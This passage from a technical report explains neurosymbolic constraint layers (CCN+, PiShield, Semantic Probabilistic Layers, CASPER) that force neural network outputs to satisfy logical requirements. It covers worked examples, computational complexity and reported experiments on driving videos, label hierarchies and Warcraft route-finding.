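In the traffic-light example, the raw scores were 0.9 for "traffic light", 0.7 for "red", 0.1 for "yellow" and 0.6 for "green". The four clauses are easy to compile because every combination of them contains both a label and its negation and can be discarded.

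If the layer settles "traffic light" first and "red" second, both keep their scores. "Yellow" stays at 0.1. The clause "not traffic light, or not red, or not green" then gives "green" an upper bound of max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3, so the program reports a red light. If the layer settles "green" before "red", the same clause gives "red" an upper bound of 0.4, and the program reports a green light. These are the final scores for three orderings:

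| Variable ordering | Traffic light | Red | Yellow | Green | Reported labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, red, yellow, green | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Traffic light, red |
| Traffic light, green, yellow, red | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Traffic light, green |
| Red, yellow, green, traffic light | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Red, green |

The last answer is absurd, but it is one of the valid labellings without a traffic light. The layer removes "traffic light", the label with the highest raw score, only because it decides that label last.

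An uncertain early label can also remove many confident later ones. Suppose the first label scores 0.51 and must not appear with any of ten later labels, which score 0.9 each. The layer lowers all ten to 0.49, although removing the first label would have been enough to satisfy the rules.

Clauses that require at least one of several labels have a similar weakness. Suppose every box in an image must contain a pedestrian, a car or a cyclist, and the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If "cyclist" comes last, its lower bound is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the program reports a cyclist, which had the lowest of the three scores. ROAD-R has two requirements of this kind, one for agents and one for locations.

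Solver repair does not need an ordering. Buleshnyi and colleagues use an exact solver that changes as few labels as possible, and they report that applying this repair at prediction time outperforms heuristic correction layers. In the traffic-light example, minimizing the number of changes leaves a three-way tie, because removing "traffic light", "red" or "green" takes one change. If the solver also weighs each change by the score's distance from 0.5, it removes "green", whose score is only 0.1 above the threshold.

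Accuracy is the first of two main considerations when choosing the label order for a sequential layer. Early labels are more likely to keep their raw scores, so it makes sense to start with the labels that the network predicts most reliably on examples outside the training set.

The ordering of the labels also affects the size of the compiled requirements. Suppose ten labels each imply X, and X implies ten further labels. If X comes last, compilation starts with it and produces 100 new clauses. If X comes first, compilation removes the other labels one by one and produces no new clauses. The ordering that gives the fewest clauses is not necessarily the most accurate. A network trained through the layer may partly adapt to the ordering, because its loss depends on the corrected scores.

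### CCN+ on driving videos

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested CCN+ on 19 datasets, including ROAD-R, and report that it outperformed both ordinary neural networks and the best existing models. For ROAD-R, Stoian and colleagues quote a rise in frame-wise mean average precision from 0.288 to 0.303, where 1 is a perfect score. This measure is calculated on individual video frames and averaged over the labels, and it counts a predicted box as correct only if it overlaps enough with the annotators' box.

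The baseline had no constraint layer, while the other system used one during training and prediction. The gain of 0.015, about 5% of the baseline's score, therefore combines the effects of correcting the outputs and training the network differently. The figure is an aggregate, and Stoian and colleagues don't report how much the gain varied between detectors or training runs.

They also show images from before and after the correction. In one, the ordinary detector places a pedestrian on the left and right pavements at once. In another, it labels one person as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and as moving both towards the car and away from it. The corrected predictions don't contain these contradictions. However, the list of 243 clauses leaves out the rule against moving in both directions at once, so a layer built from that list can't guarantee that it will prevent that error.

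### PiShield

PiShield provides these layers as a package for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The user writes the requirements in a text file, one per line, and refers to each network output by its position, counting from 0. If the outputs are traffic light, red, yellow and green, in that order, the rule that a traffic light cannot be both red and green is written `not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_3`. A file can contain linear inequalities instead of clauses.

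The function `build_shield_layer` then creates the layer from the number of outputs and the location of the file. A variable ordering is optional, although it can affect the results. The layer takes a table of predictions and returns a corrected table of the same size.

A programmer can apply the PiShield layer only at prediction time, to the outputs of a trained network. This requires no access to the network's weights or training data, so it also works for a model someone else trained. The programmer can instead use the layer during training by making it the last step of the network, so that the loss depends on the corrected scores.

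Both methods give the same guarantee, but they can differ in accuracy. The training code example by Stoian and colleagues adds the layer but doesn't show an adapted loss. In the CCN(h) experiments, training through the layer with the ordinary loss was hardly better than repairing the scores afterwards, so including the layer in training without adapting the loss may help little.

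## How can a layer weigh all valid answers at once?

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (SPL), which compares complete answers with each other. SPL starts with a probability for every complete labelling, removes the invalid labellings, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. A layer that sets labels one at a time never compares complete answers, so its result can depend on the variable ordering.

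### The formula

Write y for a complete labelling of the input x, such as "traffic light, red, not yellow, not green". The network provides q(y | x), the probability of each labelling before any requirement applies. The requirement provides c(x, y), which is 1 if the labelling is valid and 0 if it is not. The layer then computes:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of q(y′ | x) · c(x, y′) over all labellings y′

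Z(x) is the total probability that the network gives to valid labellings. For an invalid labelling, c is 0, so the final probability is exactly 0 whatever the network computed. Dividing by Z(x) leaves the relative probabilities of the valid labellings unchanged.

The division works only if Z(x) is greater than 0, which is true if at least one labelling is valid and no label has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The sigmoid function, which usually turns a network's scores into probabilities, never outputs either value. Since c can depend on x, the layer can also enforce requirements that vary with the input, for example that a path uses only the roads on the map the network received.

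In this notation, the soft penalty is −ln Z(x). Unlike the penalty, an SPL removes the invalid labellings even when Z(x) is small.

### A child and its parent

Suppose a child label implies its parent, and the network gives the child a probability of 0.6 and the parent 0.3. If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the probability of each labelling:

| Labelling | Before | Valid | After |
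|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Yes | 0.31 |
| Parent only | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Yes | 0.48 |
| Child only | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the valid labellings add up to 0.58, and "neither" is the most likely of them. The maximum layer would raise the parent's score to 0.6 and, at a threshold of 0.5, report both labels.

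The answers differ because the maximum layer can only add labels, while an SPL compares adding the parent with removing the child. Here the network gives a higher probability to the parent being absent than to the child being present. If the parent's probability were 0.45, "child and parent" would have 0.27 before rescaling and "neither" 0.22, so both layers would output both labels.

With independent probabilities, choosing the most likely valid labelling is a form of solver repair in which changing a label with probability p adds a penalty of |ln(p/(1 − p))|. In the table's example, the penalty is 0.41 for removing the child and 0.85 for adding the parent.

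This choice doesn't depend on a variable ordering or on which label is the head of a rule. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) prove in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* that two formulas with the same meaning always give the same result. They call the operation semantic conditioning and trace it to a 2014 system by Jia Deng and colleagues for hierarchies in which labels can also exclude each other.

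For the traffic-light scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the layer gives a probability of 0.47 to a red light, 0.30 to a green one and 0.02 to a yellow one. The eight labellings without a traffic light share the remaining 0.21.

### Adding up without listing

A dataset such as ROAD-R allows far too many labellings to list for every prediction. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use circuits, which are fixed arrangements of additions and multiplications. For the child and its parent, a circuit can compute the total as follows:

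Z = parent × (child + not child) + not parent × not child

With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4) + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the parent is present, the child can be present or absent, and if the parent is absent, the child must be absent too.

The saving grows quickly with the number of children. A parent with 50 children has over a quadrillion valid labellings, because each child can be present or absent when the parent is present. The circuit still has only two branches and uses about 150 additions and multiplications.

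An SPL combines a probabilistic circuit, which computes q, with a constraint circuit, which computes c. Four properties make the combination work:

- A circuit is smooth if all the inputs of each addition involve the same labels.
- It is decomposable if the inputs of each multiplication have no labels in common.
- It is deterministic if, for any labelling, at most one input of each addition is non-zero.
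- Two circuits are compatible if their multiplications split the labels into groups in the same way.

Smoothness and decomposability let the layer compute the total in one pass. When two factors share no labels, the total of their product over all labellings is the product of their totals, so the layer can total each factor separately and multiply the results.

To find the most likely labelling, the layer replaces every addition with a maximum. In the example, this gives max(0.3 × max(0.6, 0.4), 0.7 × 0.4) = max(0.18, 0.28) = 0.28. Tracing the larger values back through the circuit leads to "neither". Although the term "child + not child" always equals 1, it keeps the circuit smooth and lets the layer choose a value for the child when it takes the maximum.

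Determinism prevents the circuit from counting a labelling twice. Ahmed and colleagues require it of constraint circuits, but a formula printed in their appendix lacks it. They express "cat or dog" as "cat and (dog or not dog), or dog and (cat or not cat)". This is logically correct, but both alternatives are true of a photograph with a cat and a dog. If each animal has a probability of 0.5, adding the alternatives gives 1 instead of the correct 0.75. The formula "cat and (dog or not dog), or dog and not cat" avoids the overlap and gives 0.75.

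Multiplying two compatible circuits produces another smooth and decomposable circuit, whose size is at most the product of their sizes. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the layer can compute p(y | x) in time proportional to that product. If both circuits are also deterministic, finding the most likely labelling also takes time proportional to that product.

### From clauses to a circuit

Existing software can compile the requirement, written as a logical formula, into a sentential decision diagram. In this form of the formula, each "and" joins statements about different labels, and each "or" joins alternatives that exclude each other. Replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition turns the diagram into a constraint circuit.

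The compiler works from the bottom up, starting with each label and its negation and combining them into larger formulas according to a chosen grouping of the labels. If the same subproblem occurs in several places, the compiler can store it once and reuse it, which is why many practical requirements have compact circuits. In the worst case, though, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the requirement.

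After compilation, only the numbers entering the circuit change from one input to the next.

### Reading an answer from the probabilities

An application usually needs one labelling, and the method of choosing it affects the guarantee.

Sampling draws a labelling at random according to its probability. An invalid labelling has probability 0, so sampling never draws it. In the example, repeated draws would give "neither" about 48% of the time, "child and parent" 31% and "parent only" 21%.

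Taking the most likely complete labelling is also safe, and it gives the best chance of getting every label right. If the circuit isn't deterministic, replacing additions with maxima may miss the most likely labelling, but the labelling it finds is still valid because it has a non-zero probability.

Thresholding each label separately can break the requirement, even after renormalisation. Suppose exactly one of three labels must be present, and the layer gives each of the three valid labellings a probability of 1/3. Each label then also has a probability of 1/3, so any single threshold selects either no labels (at 0.5, for example) or all three (at 0.3), and both answers are invalid.

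A hierarchy doesn't have this problem, because after renormalisation a child is never more probable than its parent. But thresholding can still select an unlikely answer. In the worked example, the child has a probability of 0.31 and the parent 0.52, so a threshold of 0.5 gives "parent only", the least likely of the three valid labellings. That answer still has the highest expected number of correct labels, so it would be reasonable if partly correct answers were useful.

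### Training through the layer

The training loss for an SPL is −ln p(y | x), where y is the correct labelling. If the labels are independent before conditioning, the gradient of the loss with respect to each label's score before the sigmoid is the label's probability after conditioning if the label is false, and that probability minus 1 if it is true.

Suppose only the parent is true in the worked example. The gradient is 0.31 for the child and 0.52 − 1 = −0.48 for the parent, so training lowers the child's score and raises the parent's. The gradient always has the right sign, so the layer doesn't need a modified loss like C-HMCNN's. But the training labels must satisfy the requirement, because an invalid labelling has probability 0 and therefore infinite loss.

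Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that a fully correct answer stays correct when the layer is added only after ordinary training. With independent probabilities, thresholding at 0.5 selects the most likely of all labellings. If that labelling is correct, it is valid, so it is also the most likely valid one. But a partly correct answer can get worse. In the worked example, if both labels are true, the layer changes "child only", which has one label right, to "neither", which has none.

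The experiments compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 photographs with 120 labels, and ImageNet photographs with 271 labels. At every network size, both approaches got every label right on more images than an ordinary network or one trained with a soft penalty. Training through the layer helped most in the early epochs, and its advantage over adding the layer after training was smaller for larger networks.

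### What independence leaves out

The examples so far multiply separate label probabilities to obtain q, which assumes that the labels are independent. Most practical neurosymbolic systems of this kind make the same assumption, largely because it simplifies the computation, according to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025). Conditioning on a requirement makes the labels depend on each other, but only in ways that the requirement creates.

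Suppose a blurred photograph shows one animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The rules require "animal" whenever "cat" or "dog" is present. They allow "cat" and "dog" together because other photographs may show both. For this photograph, the network should give half the probability to "cat, animal" and half to "dog, animal". But once "animal" is present, the rules don't restrict the other two labels, so those labels remain independent. If each has a probability of 0.5, the layer gives "cat, dog, animal" the same probability as "cat, animal".

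A network that predicts each label independently can output too few numbers to describe every possible distribution over the valid labellings. These rules allow five labellings, so describing every distribution over them takes four numbers, but the network outputs only three. On ROAD-R, it would output only 41 numbers for millions of valid labellings.

One remedy is a mixture, a weighted average of several independent models. One model can predict "cat, not dog" and another "dog, not cat", and giving each a weight of 0.5 produces the desired answer. A mixture works with any smooth and decomposable constraint circuit, because the layer can compute the total for each model separately and then average the totals. However, several models can give probability to the same labelling, in which case the mixture is not deterministic and the layer can only approximate the most likely labelling.

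Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version with a single circuit. The network provides the weights for each addition in the constraint circuit, and those weights sum to 1. For the child and its parent, one pair of weights splits the probability between "parent" and "not parent", and another pair splits the parent's share between "child" and "not child". Every valid labelling can then have any probability, and the total is always 1, so the layer doesn't need to divide by it.

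This circuit still treats "cat" and "dog" as independent if it leaves both free whenever "animal" is present. The researchers therefore add weighted copies of the circuit or its parts. The copies allow more varied probabilities without making any invalid labelling possible.

### The dispute over independence

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection to independence in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In their example, a red light and a green light, with probabilities r and g of being on, must not both be on. The total probability of the valid labellings is Z = 1 − r·g, which reaches 1 only if r or g is 0. Minimising the soft penalty therefore pushes the network to rule out one of the lights, even if nothing in the image indicates which one.

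For any requirement, independent labels can provably give all their probability to valid labellings only if some labels are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed labels guarantee the requirement by themselves. In one simulation, a model with a separate score for each of four possible labellings could express uncertainty between the valid ones, but training still tended to favour one of them.

This result applies to the penalty but not to an SPL. As van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge, conditioning r = g = 0.5 on the rule gives each of the three valid labellings a probability of 1/3. An SPL can also get arbitrarily close to an even split between red and green; at r = g = 0.99, each colour gets almost 0.5.

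Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis even for the penalty. They argue that the bias arises because van Krieken and colleagues use only the half of the original loss that applies to examples satisfying the rule. They trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits representing the lights, including rule-breaking pairs labeled as such, and report no such bias.

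Their remedy is hard to apply to the requirements in this report. A requirement such as "stomach implies gastrointestinal system" holds for every correctly labelled example, so the training data contain no violations to learn from. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts the negative results only for models that assume independence, which it calls a modelling choice.

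### Experiments

Ahmed and colleagues compared SPLs with an ordinary network, with the soft penalty, and with a version of the penalty that also rewards confident predictions. They used three tasks:

- In the first, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its edges missing. There were 1,600 examples.
- In the second, it received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to rank the other four. The data came from 5,000 people.
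- In the third, it had to find the cheapest route across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the correct answer exactly, followed by the percentage that were valid:

| Task | Ordinary network | Soft penalty | Penalty with confidence term | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 / 7.0 | 28.5 / 75.2 | 30.1 / 91.6 | 37.6 / 100 |
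| Sushi rankings | 1.0 / 2.7 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 18.2 / 96.0 | 20.8 / 100 |
| Warcraft routes | 55.0 / 56.9 | 59.4 / 61.2 | Not reported | 78.2 / 100 |

The sushi result is modest, although guessing among the 24 possible orders would be right only about 4% of the time. On the Warcraft maps, the ordinary network got slightly more individual labels right than the SPL, 97.7% against 96.3%. However, that figure hardly changes when a route is missing a single step, even though the missing step makes the route useless.

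The Warcraft requirement also excluded some connected routes. To limit the circuit's size, the researchers allowed only paths shorter than 29, a cutoff they took from the training set. If the lowest-weight route on a new map were 29 or longer, the layer would give it a probability of 0.

They also tested the single-circuit version on 12 of the hierarchical datasets that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz had used for C-HMCNN. The SPL had significantly more exact matches than C-HMCNN on 11 and did about equally well on the other. The share of exact matches rose from 48.2% to 58.7% on Diatoms and from 79.8% to 86.1% on Imclef07a, but only from 1.4% to 2.3% on Derisi. C-HMCNN got slightly more individual labels right on 11 of the 12. This is expected, because an SPL selects a complete labelling while C-HMCNN thresholds each label.

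These experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the richer circuits. The researchers varied the number of copies on the hierarchical datasets and concluded that every dataset benefited. But their table starts at two copies, so it has no single circuit for comparison, and the best result on Diatoms came with the fewest copies.

On Warcraft maps, much of the gain may come simply from repairing invalid routes. Konathala and colleagues raised the share of optimal routes from 59.7% to 78.3% on 12-by-12 maps by adding their own layer, CASPER, to a trained network. They represented paths differently and counted any minimum-cost route as correct, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

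### Recent extensions and a failed run

Recent work applies the idea to other kinds of knowledge and output. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compiles an ontology, a formal description of classes and the relations between them, into a circuit that can serve as either a soft penalty or an SPL. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) proposes a probabilistic layer for algebraic constraints.

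*CircuitSynth* (2026) uses a probabilistic circuit to generate synthetic text data. The circuit selects a valid combination of facts, and a language model puts them into words. The circuit can't select an invalid combination, but the language model could still misstate the selected facts.

The main criticism of SPLs is how much computation they require. When Konathala and colleagues tried an SPL on 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, it exceeded their limit of five seconds per training example, although Ahmed and colleagues had obtained results on maps of that size. The two groups encoded the path requirement differently, which can greatly change the size of the compiled circuit.

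## How fast does the computing cost grow, and how far have guaranteed layers scaled?

A constraint layer takes computing time at two stages, compilation and prediction. Compilation happens once, before training, and turns the written requirements into lists of clauses or a circuit. Prediction happens for every input, including every training example. If a network trains on 10,000 examples for 300 rounds, three million raw outputs pass through the layer. An hour of compilation is therefore worthwhile if it saves a hundredth of a second per output, as long as the requirements stay the same.

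### Why no layer is fast for all clauses

A layer that accepted any set of clauses and quickly returned a valid output whenever one existed could also be used to test quickly whether clauses contradict one another. Given the clauses and any raw output, the layer would return a result that could be checked against the clauses. The clauses would contradict one another only if the result failed to satisfy them.

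Computer scientists call this question satisfiability. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for satisfiability, and most researchers believe none exists. Finding the most probable valid labelling is at least as hard, because it includes finding a valid one.

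An SPL also needs Z(x), the total probability of all valid labellings, and computing it is a form of counting. If each of n labels has a probability of 0.5, every labelling has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying Z(x) by 2ⁿ gives the number of valid labellings. With these probabilities, Z(x) would be 11/16 in the traffic-light example. This kind of problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), meaning a fast method for it could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting is at least as hard as satisfiability, since the count shows whether any solutions exist.

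Counting can be hard even when finding the best answer is easy. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, classified common kinds of requirement by both problems, assuming that the network gives each label an independent probability:

| Requirement | Finding the most probable valid labelling | Computing the total |
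|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy in which each label has at most one parent | Fast | Fast |
| Hierarchy in which labels can have several parents | Fast | #P-hard |
| Hierarchy plus pairs of labels that exclude each other | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Limit on the number of labels | Fast | Fast |
| Route through a network of one-way links without cycles | Fast | Fast |
| Route through any network, visiting no point twice | NP-hard | #P-hard |
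| Matching (a set of pairs in which nothing appears twice) | Fast | #P-hard |

In a hierarchy, each label can be given the value ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the label's predicted probability, so the value is positive if the label is more likely than not. The most probable valid labelling is the set of labels with the highest total value that also contains every member's parents. Standard network-flow algorithms find this set quickly, but they don't count the valid sets.

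For a hierarchy with several parents per label, a developer can train an ordinary network and find the best valid labelling at prediction time, but training through an SPL requires a total over all valid labellings, which is hard to compute. C-HMCNN needs neither the search nor the total because it only takes maxima.

### Conflict width

Compilation can move computation to before prediction, but it cannot eliminate it. If compilation were always fast and its result always small, compiling the clauses and making one prediction would solve satisfiability quickly. For some requirements, then, either compilation is slow or its result is very large. A slow compilation runs only once, but a large result takes more time and memory at every prediction.

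For layers that determine outputs one at a time, the amount of computation depends on how many outputs become linked. As described for CCN+, compilation adds clauses that can link outputs that do not appear together in any of the original requirements.

The conflict width measures this effect. To calculate it:

1. Draw a line between every two outputs that appear in the same clause.
2. Take the last output, and count the earlier outputs connected to it.
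3. Connect all of those earlier outputs to each other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next output from the end, until none are left.

The conflict width, w, is the largest of these counts. Konathala and colleagues prove the following bound for CASPER's compilation step:

time: at most proportional to (r + n) · k^(w + 1)

memory: at most proportional to n · k^w

Here r is the number of clauses, n is the number of outputs, and k is the largest number of values any output can take. The exponent appears because removing an output can leave a restriction on each combination of values of the w earlier outputs tied to it, and there are up to k^w combinations.

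In a chain, each clause links an output only to the next one. Every output has one earlier neighbour, so w is 1 however long the chain is. If each output has ten values, k^(w + 1) is 100, and doubling the chain's length only doubles the bound.

In a square grid, each cell shares clauses with the cells beside, above and below it. If the ordering goes row by row, then by the time compilation has removed most of the bottom row, the next cell is tied to the whole row above, so w equals the grid's side length. With yes-or-no outputs, k^(w + 1) is 8,192 for a 12-by-12 grid and about 2.1 billion for a 30-by-30 grid.

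The ordering also affects the width. In the earlier example, ten labels imply X, and X implies ten more. If X comes last, it has 20 earlier neighbours, so w is 20. If X comes first, every other label has only X as an earlier neighbour, so w is 1. The bound is a worst case, and the actual cost can be far lower. With X last, compilation produced only 100 new clauses, although 2²¹ is about two million.

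### Limits on circuit size

Circuits have a similar limit, set by the treewidth of the requirements, which is the smallest conflict width that any ordering can achieve. For n yes-or-no labels and treewidth t, a compiler can build a sentential decision diagram whose size is at most proportional to n · 2ᵗ. If the treewidth is fixed, computing the total and finding the most probable labelling therefore take time proportional to n, as Ledaguenel and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on semantic conditioning.

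A large treewidth doesn't always make the circuit large. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) argues that practical requirements usually have enough repeated structure to make compilation feasible. For instance, requiring exactly three of 100 labels to be present links every label to every other, but a small circuit can enforce this rule by keeping a running count.

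Some requirements have no small circuit. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that for matchings on a square grid, any decomposable circuit, deterministic or not, must grow exponentially with the side of the grid. Yet a standard matching algorithm finds the most probable valid labelling quickly without a circuit. A solver can also outperform a compiled circuit in practice because it can adapt its search to the probabilities of the current input, while a circuit performs the same operations each time.

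Computing cost can grow abruptly. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) reports tests on a formal description of pizzas and their toppings. Adding a second topping increased the number of yes-or-no statements from 201 to 302, but compilation time rose from 0.9 to 60 seconds, and the circuit grew from 3,182 to 12,064 nodes. With three toppings and 403 statements, compilation failed after using more than 22 gigabytes of memory. The paper attributes this to rules that tie the toppings together across each pizza and so raise the treewidth. The researchers instead trained on a version they had cut by hand to 59 statements.

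*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* accepts these limits but argues that neurosymbolic methods can still scale. It cites approximate training for protein design with several thousand interacting amino acids. It acknowledges that approximation can reduce accuracy or remove the guarantee, so such examples don't show that a guaranteed layer would scale as well.

### CASPER and outputs with several values

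CASPER is a sequential layer for outputs that each take one of several values, such as a colour. CCN+ must turn each value of such an output into a separate yes-or-no label, which increases the number of labels and clauses. CASPER's clauses instead list the permitted values.

Konathala and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the colour, shape and size of an object. The colour is yellow, red or blue, the shape is a square, circle or triangle, and the size is big or small. Anything big or yellow must be a circle:

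- the shape is a circle, or the size is small
- the shape is a circle, or the colour is red or blue

Suppose another rule, "the shape is a triangle, or the colour is yellow or red", makes every blue object a triangle. If shape comes last in the ordering, compilation finds that the first clause and the new one can require different shapes, so it adds "the size is small, or the colour is yellow or red". This rules out big blue objects before the layer gets to shape.

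This is the same idea as resolution between yes-or-no labels, but comparing clauses two at a time can miss conflicts. If three clauses allow yellow or red, red or blue, and yellow or blue, any two share a colour, but all three have none in common. Compilation has to find these larger conflicts as well.

To make a prediction, CASPER goes through the outputs in order. For each output, it substitutes the values it has already chosen into the stored clauses to find which values are allowed. Compilation ensures that there is always at least one. If the network's most probable value is allowed, the layer leaves the probabilities unchanged; otherwise, it corrects them.

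The correction chooses the allowed value t with the highest raw probability. Let A be the set of all other values whose raw probability is at least y_t − ε, where y_t is the raw probability of t and ε is a tiny margin. The new probabilities are:

z_t = (y_t + the sum of y_j over all j in A + |A| · ε) / (1 + |A|)

z_j = z_t − ε for every j in A

|A| is the number of values in A. All other probabilities stay the same. In effect, the layer averages t with the values that beat it and then puts t slightly ahead.

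In the paper's colour example, the network gives yellow 0.3, another colour 0.5 and the third colour 0.2, but only yellow is allowed. With ε = 0.01, A contains only the colour with 0.5. Yellow therefore gets (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, the colour that had 0.5 drops to 0.395, and the third stays at 0.2. The probabilities still add up to 1, and yellow now has the largest.

This formula approximates a projection, which would find the closest probabilities that make an allowed value the largest. Suppose the allowed value has probability 0.2 and the others have 0.5 and 0.3. Ignoring the tiny margin, the projection averages only the first two and gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. CASPER's formula averages all three and gives each about 0.333. This changes the third probability unnecessarily, but it avoids sorting the values, which saves time on a graphics processor.

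Konathala and colleagues prove that the approximation never changes the reported answer. With either method, each output gets the allowed value with the highest raw probability. Approximation errors also don't build up from one output to the next, because later steps use only the values chosen earlier, not their adjusted probabilities.

The theorem also shows that CASPER's complete answer is not guaranteed to be the most probable valid one, because CASPER projects each output separately. As in CCN+, the result can depend on the variable ordering.

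### Gradients that disappear

Averaging removes information that the network needs for training. In the colour example, raw probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same corrected output as 0.35 and 0.45, because both pairs sum to 0.8. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, so its gradient doesn't shift probability from the leading colour to yellow.

Suppose yellow is correct and the loss is −ln(z_yellow). The gradient with respect to yellow's corrected probability is −1/0.405, or about −2.47. The average splits this gradient equally on the way back, so yellow and the wrong colour each receive about −1.23, and training pushes both up by the same amount. In general, the layer loses one direction of the gradient for each value in A.

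Konathala and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, an extra loss term equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the raw and corrected probabilities, where λ sets the term's strength. With λ = 1, it adds 0.3 − 0.405 = −0.105 to yellow's gradient and 0.5 − 0.395 = 0.105 to the wrong colour's. Training now raises yellow more than the wrong colour. The term also brings CASPER's formula closer to the exact projection.

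The regulariser doesn't use the correct answer. It pulls the network towards whichever allowed value the layer selected. If several values are allowed and the layer selected the wrong one, the regulariser reinforces the mistake, and the ordinary loss has to counteract it.

### Routes on game maps

The experiments used three tasks, starting with the Warcraft maps. The network again looks for the route with the lowest total weight, here from the top left to the bottom right. Entering a grass tile adds 0.8 to the total, for example, and a water tile adds 9.2.

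The requirement that a route visits no cell twice is hard to compile. If it is written as local rules between neighbouring cells, the conflict width grows with the side length of the map. Konathala and colleagues instead describe the route as a sequence of positions, with one output for the cell at each step. Each clause links only two consecutive steps, so the requirements form a chain and the conflict width is 1 for any map size.

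This encoding only requires the positions to form a connected walk to the goal, so the walk can revisit cells. Preventing revisits would require clauses between every pair of steps, and the constraints would no longer form a chain. The researchers instead remove the loops afterwards and score the remaining route. On a 3-by-3 map with cells numbered 0 to 8, the walk 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 becomes 0, 3, 6, 7, 8. The guarantee of a valid simple route therefore depends on the loop removal as well as the layer.

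When the network gives each cell a score that stays the same at every step, the scores don't favor progress toward the goal. The walk therefore goes back and forth along the predicted route. In every test case, it reached the goal only at the last permitted step.

A width of 1 doesn't make compilation cheap, because each position on a 30-by-30 map can have up to 900 values, and k² is then 810,000. The researchers reduced the cost by removing impossible positions in advance. A cell is possible at a given step only if the walk can reach it in that number of moves and still get to the goal in time. On a grid, every move also changes the colour of an imaginary chessboard, which rules out half the cells at each step. The compilation costs were:

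| Map | Encoding | Clauses | Time | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | All positions | 20,448 | 38.2 s | 11 MB |
| 12 × 12 | Possible positions only | 8,839 | 2.0 s | 1.9 MB |
| 12 × 12 | Possible positions, at most 32 steps | 864 | 0.13 s | 113 KB |
| 30 × 30 | All positions | 808,200 | 32.1 hours | 2.8 GB |
| 30 × 30 | Possible positions only | 379,315 | 16 minutes | 612 MB |
| 30 × 30 | Possible positions, at most 80 steps | 10,806 | 9.1 s | 8.1 MB |

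The limits of 32 and 80 steps are the lengths of the longest optimal routes in the datasets. They save a lot of time, but the layer could never produce a longer route if a new map needed one. Ahmed and colleagues accepted the same risk when they limited route length for their SPL.

For each map size, the researchers used 10,000 training maps and 1,000 test maps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Every method used ResNet-18 as its image network. They stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

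Two of the compared systems guarantee valid outputs, CCN+ and SPL. DeepProbLog computes probabilities exactly from a logic program. The other three approximate the requirements. Scallop keeps only the most probable ways of satisfying them, DeepSoftLog combines logic programs with approximate matching of symbols, and CTSketch replaces the requirements with a compressed numerical summary. In this experiment, Scallop and DeepSoftLog used the requirements only to train the network, and CTSketch made no correction at prediction time either. The table gives the percentage of routes that were optimal, followed by the percentage that were valid, and the time for one round of training:

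| Method | 12 × 12 | 30 × 30 | Time, 12 × 12 | Time, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 59.7 / 62.5 | 5.1 / 6.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| CCN+ | 74.2 / 100 | Did not finish | 202.8 s | Did not finish |
| SPL and DeepProbLog | Did not finish | Did not finish | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Scallop | 63.6 / 66.1 | Did not finish | 1,682 s | Did not finish |
| DeepSoftLog | 65.1 / 68.3 | 4.8 / 5.8 | 616 s | 1,073 s |
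| CTSketch | 60.4 / 62.8 | 5.1 / 6.1 | 2.0 s | 18.0 s |
| CASPER | 78.7 / 100 | 12.1 / 100 | 11.8 s | 80.8 s |

On the large maps, only CASPER produced valid routes more than 7% of the time, and 40.5% of its routes were at most 10% worse than the best one, against 6.1% for ResNet-18 alone. CTSketch trained more than four times as fast as CASPER, used 1.8 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 3.3, and got slightly more individual links right (97.7% against 97.1%).

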